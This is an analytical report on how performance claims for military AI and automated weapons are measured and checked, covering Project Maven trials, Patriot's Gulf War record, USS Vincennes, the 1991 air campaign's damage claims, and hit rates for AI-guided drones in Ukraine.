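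Later sources state the claim more firmly than the original did, but do not independently confirm it. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (May 2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven programme, said that the team had managed to "match and even exceed" the older cell. A later CSET report, *Beyond Targeting* (2026), states that the task "had required a team of 2,000" in 2003, and cites only the 2024 paper.

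The two counts may also cover different people. If the 2,000 include everyone who supplied the Iraq cell with intelligence, a fair comparison would also count the satellite operators, image analysts and company engineers who supported the corps. Probasco's team saw several company engineers working beside soldiers and marines, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. Engineers also joined the corps on deployments abroad, so their presence was less artificial than in most exercises. A cell in a real war works around the clock for weeks, so if the 20 people fill only one shift, three shifts would need 60.

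Even a careful count would not isolate the effect of the AI. Between 2003 and the exercises, the army also gained better satellites, faster networks and digital forms that replaced telephone calls. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, not taking part in an exercise. The comparison makes it plausible that Maven saves a lot of labour, but the ratio of one to a hundred is not a measurement that applies to other headquarters.

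The published result for speed is even vaguer. Whitworth said that during a recent exercise one unit's targeting cell took minutes instead of hours to go from detecting a target to engaging it. He seems to have been comparing the cell with its own earlier times, but he did not name the unit or the exercise, give exact times, or say whether the faster cell chose the right targets.

The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour, which often appears beside these, is a goal. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds to decide whether to choose or dismiss a target.

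Scarlet Dragon seems to have been most useful for finding faults. Soldiers told Probasco that they once noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it in different conditions. Operators also learned to switch algorithms off when accuracy fell. Both are signs of competent users, though Probasco reports no error rates from before or after the developers' changes. The corps had hired a company, MORSE, to test the software continuously, so such rates probably exist.

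### The 60 and 84 per cent

The accuracy figures usually cited for Maven come from outside the CSET paper. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. The newspaper took these figures from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which credited Pentagon data, so they describe software from 2024 or earlier. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine.

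These figures measure accuracy and compare Maven with people, so they are more useful than the staffing ratio. But Air Force Times does not explain whether "60 per cent" is Maven's recall, its precision, or the share of objects it named correctly after somebody had outlined them. The article also does not report whether the analysts saw the same images as the model, how long they had, or whether the images came from Scarlet Dragon.

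A model that scores lower than people may still help them if it is fast and finds things they overlook, so the 24-point gap doesn't show that the analysts would be better off without Maven. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven detected the man in the same video in less than a second.

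Older figures can't be combined with these to show a trend. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings, a week after combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true of the same model. If it correctly identifies 80 of 100 real objects but also marks 100 rocks and trees, it has found 80 per cent of the objects, and 56 per cent of its marks are wrong. The 80 per cent from 2017 and the 60 per cent from 2024 probably measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that Maven got worse.

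Later official statements are mostly about speed. Whitworth said in 2025 that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of progress was how long the models take to reach an answer, and reported that this had improved by 80 per cent in a year. A model can become faster without becoming more accurate. He also announced that his agency had accredited two models under its new standards, which suggests that somebody had examined their accuracy. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found no indication that the Pentagon had department-wide measures of how accurate its algorithms are.

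### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The American 10th Mountain Division used an AI system called GAMBLER at Combined Resolve, an exercise in Germany that prepared a multinational brigade for NATO duties. GAMBLER detects objects in drone images near the front and sends them to soldiers' handheld devices over tactical radios. Whitworth said in May 2025 that his agency's team "exceeded everyone's expectations" by fitting the technology quickly into the unit's existing equipment. That result concerns integration, and his account of the trial includes no count of correct, wrong or missed detections and no comparison with a unit that lacked the system.

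GAMBLER also lets units train a new model in the field within hours or days instead of months. This is valuable in a war, but it makes the results of an exercise harder to interpret. If soldiers train a model on images of the German training area, it should do well there the next day, but its score will provide little evidence of how it would perform in Estonia. The unit's ability to train a good model quickly could carry over. To measure that ability, the organisers would have to move the unit to unfamiliar ground, time how long it takes to train a new model, and test the model on images that weren't used to train it.

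In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, in December 2025, the corps and the Air Force practised loading a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while the crew received target data through Maven. This tested whether data reached a moving launcher. V Corps, the US Army's corps for Europe, used Maven in Warfighter Exercise 26-03 in 2026. In *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, Sergeant Major David Huntington credits such systems with "accelerating the decision-making process and enhancing its quality". His judgement concerns speed and quality as users experienced them, and implicitly compares the systems with ordinary staff work.

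Published results from the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments include scores for AI tools and for human planners working on the same problems. However, the experiments were contests designed to produce such scores, and the planners were not commanding a battalion at the same time.

### When a result carries over

The war in Ukraine was an unplanned test of what the 18th Airborne Corps had learned in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, and the corps's procedure for finding targets and passing them on still worked. By May 2022, after some early technical difficulties, the corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. According to Kraus, the most it sent in a day was 267.

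Recognition carried over less well from exercises to combat. Besides snow, the algorithms had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and long after its deployment Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. Manson said in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the technology "still wasn't good enough", although officials could argue internally that it was very helpful. The difference probably arose because the corps took its staff, software and habits with it, while the ground, weather and wrecks were new.

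A Maven model's success rate had similarly dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A log of the weather, time of day and altitude of every flight in Afghanistan would have supported a forecast of 70 per cent for a clear afternoon in the Philippines, because it would have left out the colour of the background.

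An exercise result can therefore be applied to combat only if somebody knows which conditions change the model's performance, records them for every detection, and makes sure they all occur in the exercise. The model must also perform equally well under the same condition in the exercise and in combat. Some deviations from training conditions affect accuracy far more than others, and the same deviation can ruin one model and barely affect another. The Modern War Institute (2026) states the problem in more absolute terms: "Any deviation in operational conditions from training conditions impacts algorithmic accuracy."

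*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested two image-recognition networks on aerial pictures of people, with and without falling snow added to the images. The snow reduced the simpler network's accuracy from 73.1 to 58.2 per cent, and that of the other, a ResNet, from 94.3 to 89.7 per cent.

Suppose these rates came from an exercise in which 10 per cent of the images had snow, and the force now expects a winter campaign in which 60 per cent will. The analyst keeps the rate for each condition and changes only the mix of conditions. The simpler network's expected rate in the winter campaign is then 0.4 × 73.1 + 0.6 × 58.2, or 64.2 per cent.

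| | Simpler network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, 10 per cent snow | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Winter campaign, 60 per cent snow | 64.2% | 91.5% |

The new figure is less certain than the old one because it depends mainly on results in snow, the condition the exercise covered least. If only 20 of 200 exercise images had snow, the margin of error for the simpler network would be about 6 percentage points in the exercise and 13 in the campaign. Real snow also covers vehicles and hides tracks, unlike flakes drawn onto a picture.

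The same sum works for recall if the weights match the mix of vehicles present. The analyst cannot average precision this way because it also depends on how many tractors and wrecks the drone passes. Instead, the analyst has to estimate the numbers of correct and false marks separately, then divide the correct marks by the total.

### Conditions the exercise never included

If the exercise took place in July, the calculation lacks the simpler network's accuracy on snowy images. The analyst knows only that the network scores 73.1 per cent without snow and that 60 per cent of the campaign's images will contain snow. Its overall accuracy could be anything from 29 per cent, if it fails on every snowy image, to 89 per cent, if it gets all of them right. More flights in July would make the 73.1 per cent estimate more precise but leave this range almost unchanged.

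An analyst cannot reliably use one model's loss in snow to predict another's. The ResNet lost 4.6 points. Subtracting the same amount from the simpler network's score gives a forecast of 68.5 per cent on snowy images, but that network scored 58.2 per cent. An analyst also cannot rely on a model's confidence to show when it is performing badly. An experimental US Air Force targeting model scored about 25 per cent in real conditions with a confidence of 90 per cent, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021. He called the model "confidently wrong" and said it had been trained on the wrong data.

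Untested combinations of conditions are easier to overlook. Suppose the drone's model finds 90 per cent of vehicles in the open on bare ground, 70 per cent in the open in snow, and 50 per cent under nets on bare ground. The exercise included both snow and nets, but never nets in snow, so its data fit three different predictions for that combination equally well. If snow always lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points, the model will find 30 per cent of those vehicles. If snow always lowers the rate by two-ninths, it will find 39 per cent. White nets under fresh snow might bring the rate close to zero.

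Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and no battalion will train in all of them. Organisers can fill the most important gaps with small trials alongside the exercise, such as parking six vehicles under nets on the first snowy morning and flying the drone over them. The US Naval Research Laboratory takes a similarly methodical approach to sensors that record many wavelengths of light. In Naval Aviation News (2026), project lead Katarina Doctor describes changing the targets and viewing them with different sensors to learn how an object's appearance varies with its material, the weather and the sensor.

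Exercises can test a model in conditions that planners anticipate, such as snow, camouflage nets and dusk. But tanks without turrets became a common sight only after the fighting had started, and an enemy who learns what the model recognises will keep producing objects that no exercise included. To test the model on these objects, the force needs new recordings from the war and someone to establish what they show.

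## What have combat records shown about earlier automated weapons?

The Patriot air-defence system, the Aegis combat system and the guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War tracked targets and steered weapons using rules written by engineers, not machine learning. Their combat records are still worth studying because auditors, physicists and congressional investigators examined them publicly and in unusual depth. They could often explain why a particular weapon had failed, but they had great difficulty establishing how often it had worked.

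### Patriot's falling success rate

The US Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles, which its engineers had altered for longer range, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, reports that Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them, roughly 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. An engagement means that a battery fired at least one Patriot at a Scud, regardless of the result.

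General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, once gave Patriot's record as 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush gave it as 41 out of 42, according to TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The rate then fell in stages:

| Date | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | Patriot "intercepted" the Scud | 96% (45 of 47) |
| February 1992 | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or diverted it from a protected area | About 70% |
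| April 1992 | Patriot destroyed, weakened or diverted the warhead | 59% (about 26 of 44) |
| April 1992 | Patriot destroyed the warhead | 52% (about 23 of 44) |
| April 1992 | The same, counting only cases in which the Army had high confidence | 25% (about 11 of 44) |
| September 1992 | The same, counting only cases in which auditors found strong evidence | 9% (about 4 of 44) |

The last four rows describe the same engagements in the same Army study. They differ only in what counts as success and how much proof is required.

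In the Gulf War, the Army at first counted an "intercept" whenever a Patriot came within lethal range of a Scud and its fuse went off, whether or not the Scud was destroyed, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which a Patriot was likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a probable kill, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). The system's own output was therefore being used as evidence that it worked. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur told the committee that on the first day Patriots operated in Israel, the batteries reported hits on missiles that went on to explode on the ground.

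### Telephone calls and filled-in craters

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the 70 per cent claim to its sources. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, described two main documents.

One record was a large spreadsheet that an Army air-defence manager had compiled from telephone calls to units in the Gulf, the Pentagon and the Patriot project office. In several instances, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. In others, the manager's call notes recorded that a Patriot had diverted a Scud, but his spreadsheet listed the warhead as destroyed. He was not surprised by these discrepancies, as he had kept the spreadsheet to follow events and had never meant it for analysing performance.

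The other document, a draft Army Ballistic Research Laboratory report on ground damage, covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. One engineer did the fieldwork in 24 days and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and taken away the debris. A photograph that supposedly showed a warhead disabled by a Patriot showed a fuel tank.

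The draft report also counted a warhead as destroyed by Patriot unless someone found warhead damage on the ground, although some units never looked for any. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended the use of ground damage as evidence. He told the House committee that a Scud warhead held enough explosive to demolish almost any house, so the devastation in a populated area would be unmistakable.

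That argument works in a city, but in about a fifth of the Army's claimed warhead kills, the warhead could have come down in open or thinly populated country, according to the Congressional Research Service study *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992). *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) notes that Scuds were also so inaccurate that fewer than one in four reportedly caused casualties or significant damage. If three in four Scuds would have done no noticeable damage anyway, a defence that never hit anything would score 75 per cent under the Army's assumption.

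An unexploded warhead was weak evidence that a Patriot had intercepted a Scud. The Army counted a dud as a kill if a Patriot had been fired at the Scud, but warheads also failed when none had been. On 19 January 1991, before any Patriot was operational in Israel, a Scud hit a building in Tel Aviv and its warhead ended up intact in a ground-floor jewellery shop. The House committee found that some other Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and left duds or partly burned warheads. These Scuds could have served as a comparison group to show how often warheads failed when no Patriot was fired.

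Hildreth also criticised the scoring categories. Analysts had to score each engagement as a destroyed warhead, a diverted or weakened warhead, or a failure, and they tended to score a kill when the evidence was incomplete or contradictory. Hildreth suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". According to Sullivan and colleagues, the Army's revised study scored two engagements as unknown, which still seems very few for such poor records.

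### Four strong cases out of 44

The Army dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records from individual units and produced the lower figures of April 1992. GAO then reviewed the cases in which the Army was most confident. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of cases and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent.

The percentages in GAO's report on the Patriot are shares of the Scuds engaged, about 4 and 7 out of 44 according to Sullivan and colleagues. A summary of the report mistakenly refers to 9 per cent of Patriot "launches", which would be about 14 of the 158 missiles fired.

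Strong evidence included recovered Scuds with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in them, and radar data that showed debris in the air after the Patriot exploded. In the weaker cases, either the computer recorded an interception and nobody reported damage on the ground, or radar showed only that a Patriot came close. The Army had listed all 11 cases as "high confidence", but Patriot's deputy project manager told GAO that this meant only higher confidence than in the other cases.

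The 9 per cent is the share of engagements for which strong proof of success happened to survive, not an estimate of Patriot's success rate. The Army had also searched for that proof unevenly, a case of selective verification. There is similar proof of some failures. Even Stein and Kant, who criticise much of the later video analysis, accept that 8 of the engaged Scuds caused significant damage and therefore count as failures. With 4 successes and 8 failures out of 44, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the other engagements failed, to 82 per cent, if they all succeeded. The lower limit depends on accepting GAO's four cases, and Hildreth thought the Army's earlier data would support only one.

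Moshe Arens and Dan Shomron, Israel's defence minister and chief of staff during the 1991 Gulf War, said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The US Army claimed success in 40 per cent of engagements there. The gap arose partly because an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, whereas the Army could count a diverted warhead as a success.

### What television cameras recorded

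Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first challenged the Army by comparing damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived. There was more damage afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison could not separate Patriot's effect from changes in where the Scuds fell. The result was still hard to reconcile with a success rate of 96 per cent.

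Postol and George Lewis, also at MIT, then analysed news crews' film of 33 attempts by individual Patriots to hit 18 Scuds, about 38 per cent of all such attempts in the war. Many of the crews had recorded the engagements from their hotels. Lewis and Postol found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

The cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the usual interception altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot had to explode within roughly 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it. The frame rate was therefore far too low to confirm a hit, but the footage could rule one out.

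Air friction stops the hot gas from a Patriot's explosion almost at once, so the fireball marks a fixed point in the sky. Lewis and Postol measured the distance on the screen between the fireball and the Scud in the first frame that showed both. They divided it by the distance the Scud moved on the screen from one frame to the next. If the fireball lies on the Scud's path, the viewing angle shortens both distances equally, so the ratio does not depend on where the camera stood. In an engagement over Riyadh on 26 January, the first fireball appeared nine such steps behind the Scud:

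9 × 70 metres = 630 metres

The Scud may have moved up to one step between the explosion and the frame, so the miss could have been as small as 560 metres, which is still more than 50 times the lethal distance. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the miss distance was at least about three times the lethal distance.

On video, the fireball of a second Patriot covered the same Scud, which neither proved nor ruled out a hit. The footage continued, and 11 seconds later the warhead exploded on the ground. A reporter called the site a wasteland, and nobody reported damage. The Army apparently counted this engagement as a success.

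A Patriot could also hit a Scud without destroying its warhead. In an engagement the night before, the Scud suddenly brightened as it left the Patriot's fireball, which strongly suggests a hit. There was a flash on the ground 4.23 seconds after the Patriot exploded, which is consistent with the time the warhead would have needed to fall.

GAO was as sceptical of the videos as it was of the Army's data. In *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), it concluded that nobody could rely on them to determine how many Scuds Patriot had hit, though it did not make its own technical review of the videos. The experts it consulted objected that one camera cannot show depth, that test ranges film Patriot at 120 to 250 frames a second, and that some tapes might combine pieces of different engagements. They also disputed Postol's estimate that the fireball was more than 100 metres across, because a test photograph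 showed it as about 10 metres. Peter Zimmerman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies added that a camera with a low frame rate always shows the Patriot exploding behind the Scud, so a clean hit can look like a miss.

These are good reasons to distrust an apparent miss of 30 metres, but weak reasons to distrust one of 560 metres. The size of the fireball hardly matters if the Scud is well outside it. Tape can be spliced, but the film of 26 January was uncut. Sullivan and colleagues examined the technical objections in detail, found them "largely wanting", and concluded that the Army should have used the videos.

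The videos make the Army's 52 per cent success rate hard to believe, but they cannot establish the true rate. News crews filmed in only a few cities, and they missed engagements when clouds blocked the view or they did not point their cameras in time. The 18 engagements they filmed are therefore not a random sample of the 44.

### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that portable recorders were available, but American commanders declined to use them because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown. Operators could print some of the radar data by pressing a button, but few did so during an attack. Israeli units attached recorders, but only late in the war. Lewis and Postol report that digital recorders captured just three of the roughly 47 engagements in the early count.

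Those few recordings were of little use for calculating a success rate, but Israeli data revealed a deadly fault. After Patriot's radar detected a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only a limited area there, called the range gate. It based this prediction on the Scud's speed and the time.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer worked with only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest. This lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count, which is trivial until the system has been running for days. After 100 hours, the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second:

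3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

GAO's table gives the resulting shift of the range gate, which corresponds to a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres a second:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot project office received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Because the shift grew by a steady 2.5 percentage points an hour, a battery would reach that limit after about 20 hours.

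Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they did not use the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run, because they assumed that other units ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. On 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

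On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when its radar searched the wrong place for an incoming Scud, and the battery did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

A recording of a Scud drifting away from the centre of the range gate was enough to reveal this fault, even without knowing whether any warhead had been destroyed. Officials lacked much simpler information about how long each of the other batteries had been running. A log of each battery's start time would have shown that their assumption was wrong.

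Every success rate in the first table leaves out the failure at Dhahran, the deadliest of the war. The rates are calculated per engagement, and by the usual definition there was no engagement at Dhahran because the battery never fired. The rates also exclude missiles wasted on debris or false targets, which made up at least 45 per cent of the missiles Patriot batteries fired, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

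### What the crew of USS Vincennes remembered

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died.

Officers directly involved later gave wrong accounts of basic facts, including whether the airliner had been climbing or descending as it flew towards the ship. Hildreth reports that the recorded Aegis radar data proved them wrong. This mattered because an aircraft descending towards a warship looks much more like an attacker than one that is climbing. An operator also reported pressing the correct button a few times to make part of the ship's defences respond, but had actually pressed the wrong button 23 times.

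Investigators who had only the crew's accounts might have looked for two faults in Aegis, a radar that wrongly showed the aircraft descending and equipment that failed to carry out a correct command. The recordings pointed to crew error instead, and Hildreth writes that human error "probably" led to the shootdown. But the recorded button presses don't show why an operator kept pressing the wrong button. The cause may have been panic, poor training or a confusing panel, and an engineer would count a confusing panel as a fault in the system.

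Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the case raised serious questions about reports of other incidents that had not been recorded. Hildreth had the same doubt about Patriot, because the Army's study relied heavily on what crews reported afterward.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot had a much better record against missiles in the 2003 Iraq war than in 1991, and the evidence for it was also much better. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The task force called eight of these engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them to confirm the result, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The Iraqi missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, so the result does not show how much Patriot itself had improved.

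The denominator was again in dispute. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information called the Army's claim of a perfect record "a wild twisting of the facts", because an Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches and only nine interceptions. Nine is the fairer denominator for judging the interceptors, since a battery should not fire at missiles headed for empty desert. The 23 launches are more relevant to how much of Iraq's missile force the defences could cover.

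Patriot batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. The task force estimated that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill somebody. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent of sorties. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft were the only targets it engaged, 18 per cent of its targets were friendly.

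The task force could identify general weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friend from foe worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had poor links with other air-defence systems and sometimes even with their own headquarters. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft.

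The exact causes were harder to establish because each incident involved a chain of failures, and the task force found that there was "often insufficient data" to identify them precisely. A battery's log could at best have shown the information available to the battery. Investigators would also have needed records from the aircraft, the headquarters and the links between them to explain why nobody corrected that information.

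### Bombs, aircraft and destroyed targets

The 1991 air campaign produced far more data than Patriot did. American aircraft flew about 40,000 missions against targets on the ground, and GAO regarded the combat data as an extension of the results from operational tests. After studying these data, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) rejected several well-known claims:

| Claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|
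| F-117 stealth aircraft hit with 80 per cent of their bombs | The hit rate was between 41 and 60 per cent |
| 98 per cent of Tomahawk cruise missile launches succeeded | This figure did not accurately reflect how effective the missiles were |
| One laser-guided bomb could destroy one target | Each destroyed target received 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on average |

Some of the F-117's reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. The Tomahawk figure was accurate for launches, but it could be mistaken for the success rate of whole missions, which also depends on whether the missile hits its target.

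The bomb tonnage disproves the idea that one bomb was generally enough, but it does not measure how accurately each bomb fell. A target could be an entire air base with many buildings, and commanders may have attacked some targets again because they did not know the first strike had worked. The average for guided bombs ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons, depending on the kind of target.

Damage assessments during the war also listed 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites (76 per cent) as destroyed by air strikes. Later inspections showed that planners had not known about all the sites. By 1996 the CIA's list of suspected chemical weapons sites alone had 34 entries. The two lists count sites differently, but the 76 per cent figure covered only the sites that planners had found.

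GAO also compared the types of aircraft and bombs used against targets that were fully destroyed with those used against targets that were not. To make the comparison fairer, it looked at 49 targets that both the F-117 and the older F-111F had attacked, and at 22 on which both had used the same two types of laser-guided bomb.

This removes some of the confounding, because both aircraft faced the same buildings and, in the smaller group, used the same bombs. But weather, tactics and air defences still differed from one night to the next. It also makes it harder to tell which aircraft caused the damage. If an F-117 hits a bunker on Monday and an F-111F hits it on Wednesday, a satellite photograph taken on Friday cannot show which one destroyed it. The same problem applies to weapons, because the average destroyed target had received both guided and unguided bombs.

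GAO concluded that even the best available data did not allow a comprehensive comparison of how effective each aircraft and weapon had been. It could not confirm or refute some of the manufacturers' and the Pentagon's claims. GAO also warned that the campaign's unusual conditions limited its lessons for other wars.

### Why faults are easier to prove than success rates

One good recording can be enough to find a fault, because investigators can test their explanation afterwards. GAO checked the cause of the Dhahran failure by examining the program's instructions and repeating the key calculations for the correction. Any other battery with the same software would have made the same error after running for the same number of hours. A recording can also establish the order of events, as it did on the Vincennes, if it covers everyone involved.

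Estimating a success rate requires independent evidence about a representative sample of cases. In 1991 the US Space Command gave the Army good data on Scud launches, but the Army had little reliable evidence of what happened to the warheads. In 2003 other sensors provided that evidence, so the result against the nine missiles is believable. A recorder on the weapon would not have been enough in either war, because Patriot's own data could not prove that a warhead had been destroyed.

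## What do performance claims from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran establish?

Readers need the same information to judge claims about AI in recent wars as to judge Patriot's success rate: who made the claim, what they counted, out of how many, compared with what, and how anyone checked the outcomes. Most public claims include only one or two of these details. The figures also measure different things, mainly hits in Ukraine, identification of people in Gaza, and volume and speed in Iran.

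### Hit rates for AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots steer small first-person-view (FPV) drones into their targets by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone during the final approach. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software on the drone steers it for the last few hundred metres.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, is the source of the most quoted figures for this technology. It puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, and concludes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed. It bases these numbers on agreement among several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies,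 and gives no count of flights with or without autonomous navigation. The interviewees may agree because they have all heard the same numbers, and some of the companies sell guidance software, so they have an interest in reporting a large improvement.

The multiple depends on the baseline. A rise from 20 to 80 per cent is fourfold, but a rise from 10 to 70 per cent is sevenfold. Front-line operators told CSIS that success rates are 10 to 15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. An unnamed official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gave 30 to 50 per cent for manually controlled drones in general in 2024. Against a baseline of 30 to 50 per cent, a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

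The success rates for the two groups may also have different denominators. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, and jamming, faults and bad weather stop 50 of them before they find a target. The other 50 lock on and 38 hit. The success rate is 76 per cent of the drones that locked on, but 38 per cent of those launched. If 15 of 100 manual drones hit, a guided launch is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as a manual one. An analyst who compared 76 with 15 per cent would report a fivefold improvement.

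It is also unclear whether a "hit" means the same thing in both groups. Ukrainian crews expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. If crews count a manual mission as successful only when it destroys the tank, the comparison favours the guided drones.

CSIS adds that guided drones often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same claim in another form, because a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a success rate of 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

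People state figures like these with more certainty as they repeat them. Breaking Defense (2025) used the three- to fourfold improvement to project "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if Ukraine deployed a million AI-assisted drones. But if half of a force's drones become four times as likely to hit and the rest stay the same, total hits rise to only 2.5 times the original number. Any further increase has to come from flying more drones. An estimate can also lose its attribution within a single document. The founder of Griselda, a company whose software analyses intercepted calls and messages, estimated that it reduces human labour by 99 per cent. The summary of the CSIS study presents that figure as a finding, without naming him.

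### From trials to the front

Claims from smaller samples that give the number of attempts are more informative. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module called TFL-1. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a Le Monde report that the module's first 10 test launches all hit their targets. The Nemesis Brigade then bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded.

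If the true hit rate had been the same in testing and combat, the chance of all 10 misses falling among the 20 combat strikes would have been about 0.6 per cent. Combat was therefore almost certainly harder, unless the testers and the brigade counted hits differently. But with only 20 strikes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the combat hit rate is wide, from 27 to 73 per cent.

A hit rate of 50 per cent may still be a large improvement, depending on how often the same pilots hit without the module. The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, claims that the module makes strikes two to four times more effective, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. If so, pilots who hit 50 per cent of the time in combat with the module would hit 12.5 to 25 per cent of the time without it, which roughly fits the CSIS range. Azhnyuk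 was one of the people CSIS interviewed, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

The Nemesis Brigade's deputy commander gave a lower hit rate for its mid-range drones in Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026). The two rates don't conflict, because mid-range drones fly much further and a rate per sortie includes drones lost on the way. Claims about moving targets are harder to reconcile. Makers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The reports may describe different products at different dates. A maximum speed also doesn't show how often the drone hits at that speed.

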